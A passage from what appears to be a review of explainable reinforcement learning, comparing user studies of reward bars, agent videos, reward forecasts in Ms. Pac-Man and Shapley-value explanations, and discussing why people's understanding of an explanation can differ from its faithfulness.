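Reward bars and videos together beat either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001), while the two did not differ significantly from each other. In the second study, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study doesn't have this problem.

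The videos may not account for all of the improvement. According to the caption of Amitai and colleagues' example, the reward bars shown alone described only the chosen action, while the combination also included bars for the alternative. People could then compare the two actions reward by reward, as in an RDX, which may have helped them even without a video. These agents also used an HRA-style network, so the same doubts apply to the bars as in the earlier study.

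Participants' opinions did not match their performance. In the second study, 53 per cent ranked the combination last, although participants answered the most questions correctly with it, and 57 per cent ranked the videos first. In the first study, people who saw only a behaviour summary had the fewest correct answers but the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7. The differences in satisfaction were not significant.

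### Recognising a goal from expected rewards

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested a version of Temporal Reward Decomposition, which splits a Q-value by time. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and had to identify an agent's goal four times with each:

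| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People who saw the reward forecast did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, mainly because of one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, and people identified it 50.5 per cent of the time. For the other three goals, they were right about 30 per cent of the time on average. Splitting the forecast by type of reward would probably have made the task much easier, because the labels would have named dots or ghosts. Septon and colleagues similarly suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task in their own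 study too well.

People could not tell which explanations had helped them. They rated the reward forecast lowest for understanding and the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, yet the forecast led to more correct answers than the description. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the description, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported ratings cannot establish whether an explanation works. Their reward forecasts might do better with clearer instructions, since several participants said the survey or the explanations confused them.

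### Shapley values and human readers

These results provide little evidence about Shapley values. SARFA's scores are not Shapley values, and an explanation of one action is poorly suited to identifying a long-term goal. The human study by Qian and colleagues tested decision trees fitted to an agent, not their SHAP values.

The SVERL papers use worked examples and report no user study. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that further work, often "psychological and sociological", is needed to derive explanations that improve a user's understanding. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* calls formal user studies essential, in part to find out when its approximations become unreliable. These studies would need to test whether people can distinguish between behaviour, outcomes and predictions. SVERL's inventors gave a persuasive account of the swapped values in Taxi,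 which suggests that even experts may struggle to interpret the numbers.

The strategy-game study gives some idea of how much readers might have to take in from a table of features and reward components. Its combined explanation had 24 reward bars, one for each combination of action and component, and five saliency maps for each bar, for a total of 120 maps in a game with only four possible actions.

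### Why understanding and faithfulness can come apart

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can improve people's answers without being faithful. Suppose the highway study had replaced the reward bars with a label showing the rewards the designer had set, such as 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants would have identified almost every preference. But the label would be the same in every state and would not depend on the Q-values, so it would still list 8 for speeding up even if a fault in the network had made the agent brake.

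In the study by Towers and colleagues, people gave the most correct answers with training videos, which showed what the agent did in a similar situation but not how it weighed its options. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that an explanation reveals the agent's reasoning. Trust is even weaker evidence, because people can feel confident in an explanation that leaves them no better at the task than guessing.

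A faithful explanation can also fail to help. The paranoid agent's reward bars correctly showed the exaggerated penalties it added up to make its decision, yet most people who saw them did not mention the fault. Some may have run out of time or looked at the wrong bar, and others may have taken the penalties for sensible caution. An explanation can also leave out what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to predict the agent's next move may do better by looking at the map.

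A user study could get closer to testing faithfulness by giving some participants reward bars from a different state or agent, without telling them. If they answered questions about the agent's choices as well as participants who saw the real bars, the real bars could not have been the source of the second group's understanding. None of the studies of reward bars described here included such a comparison. Even if participants did clearly better with the real bars, this would show only that the bars contain information about the agent. Researchers would still need to compare the bars with the Q-values the agent used.
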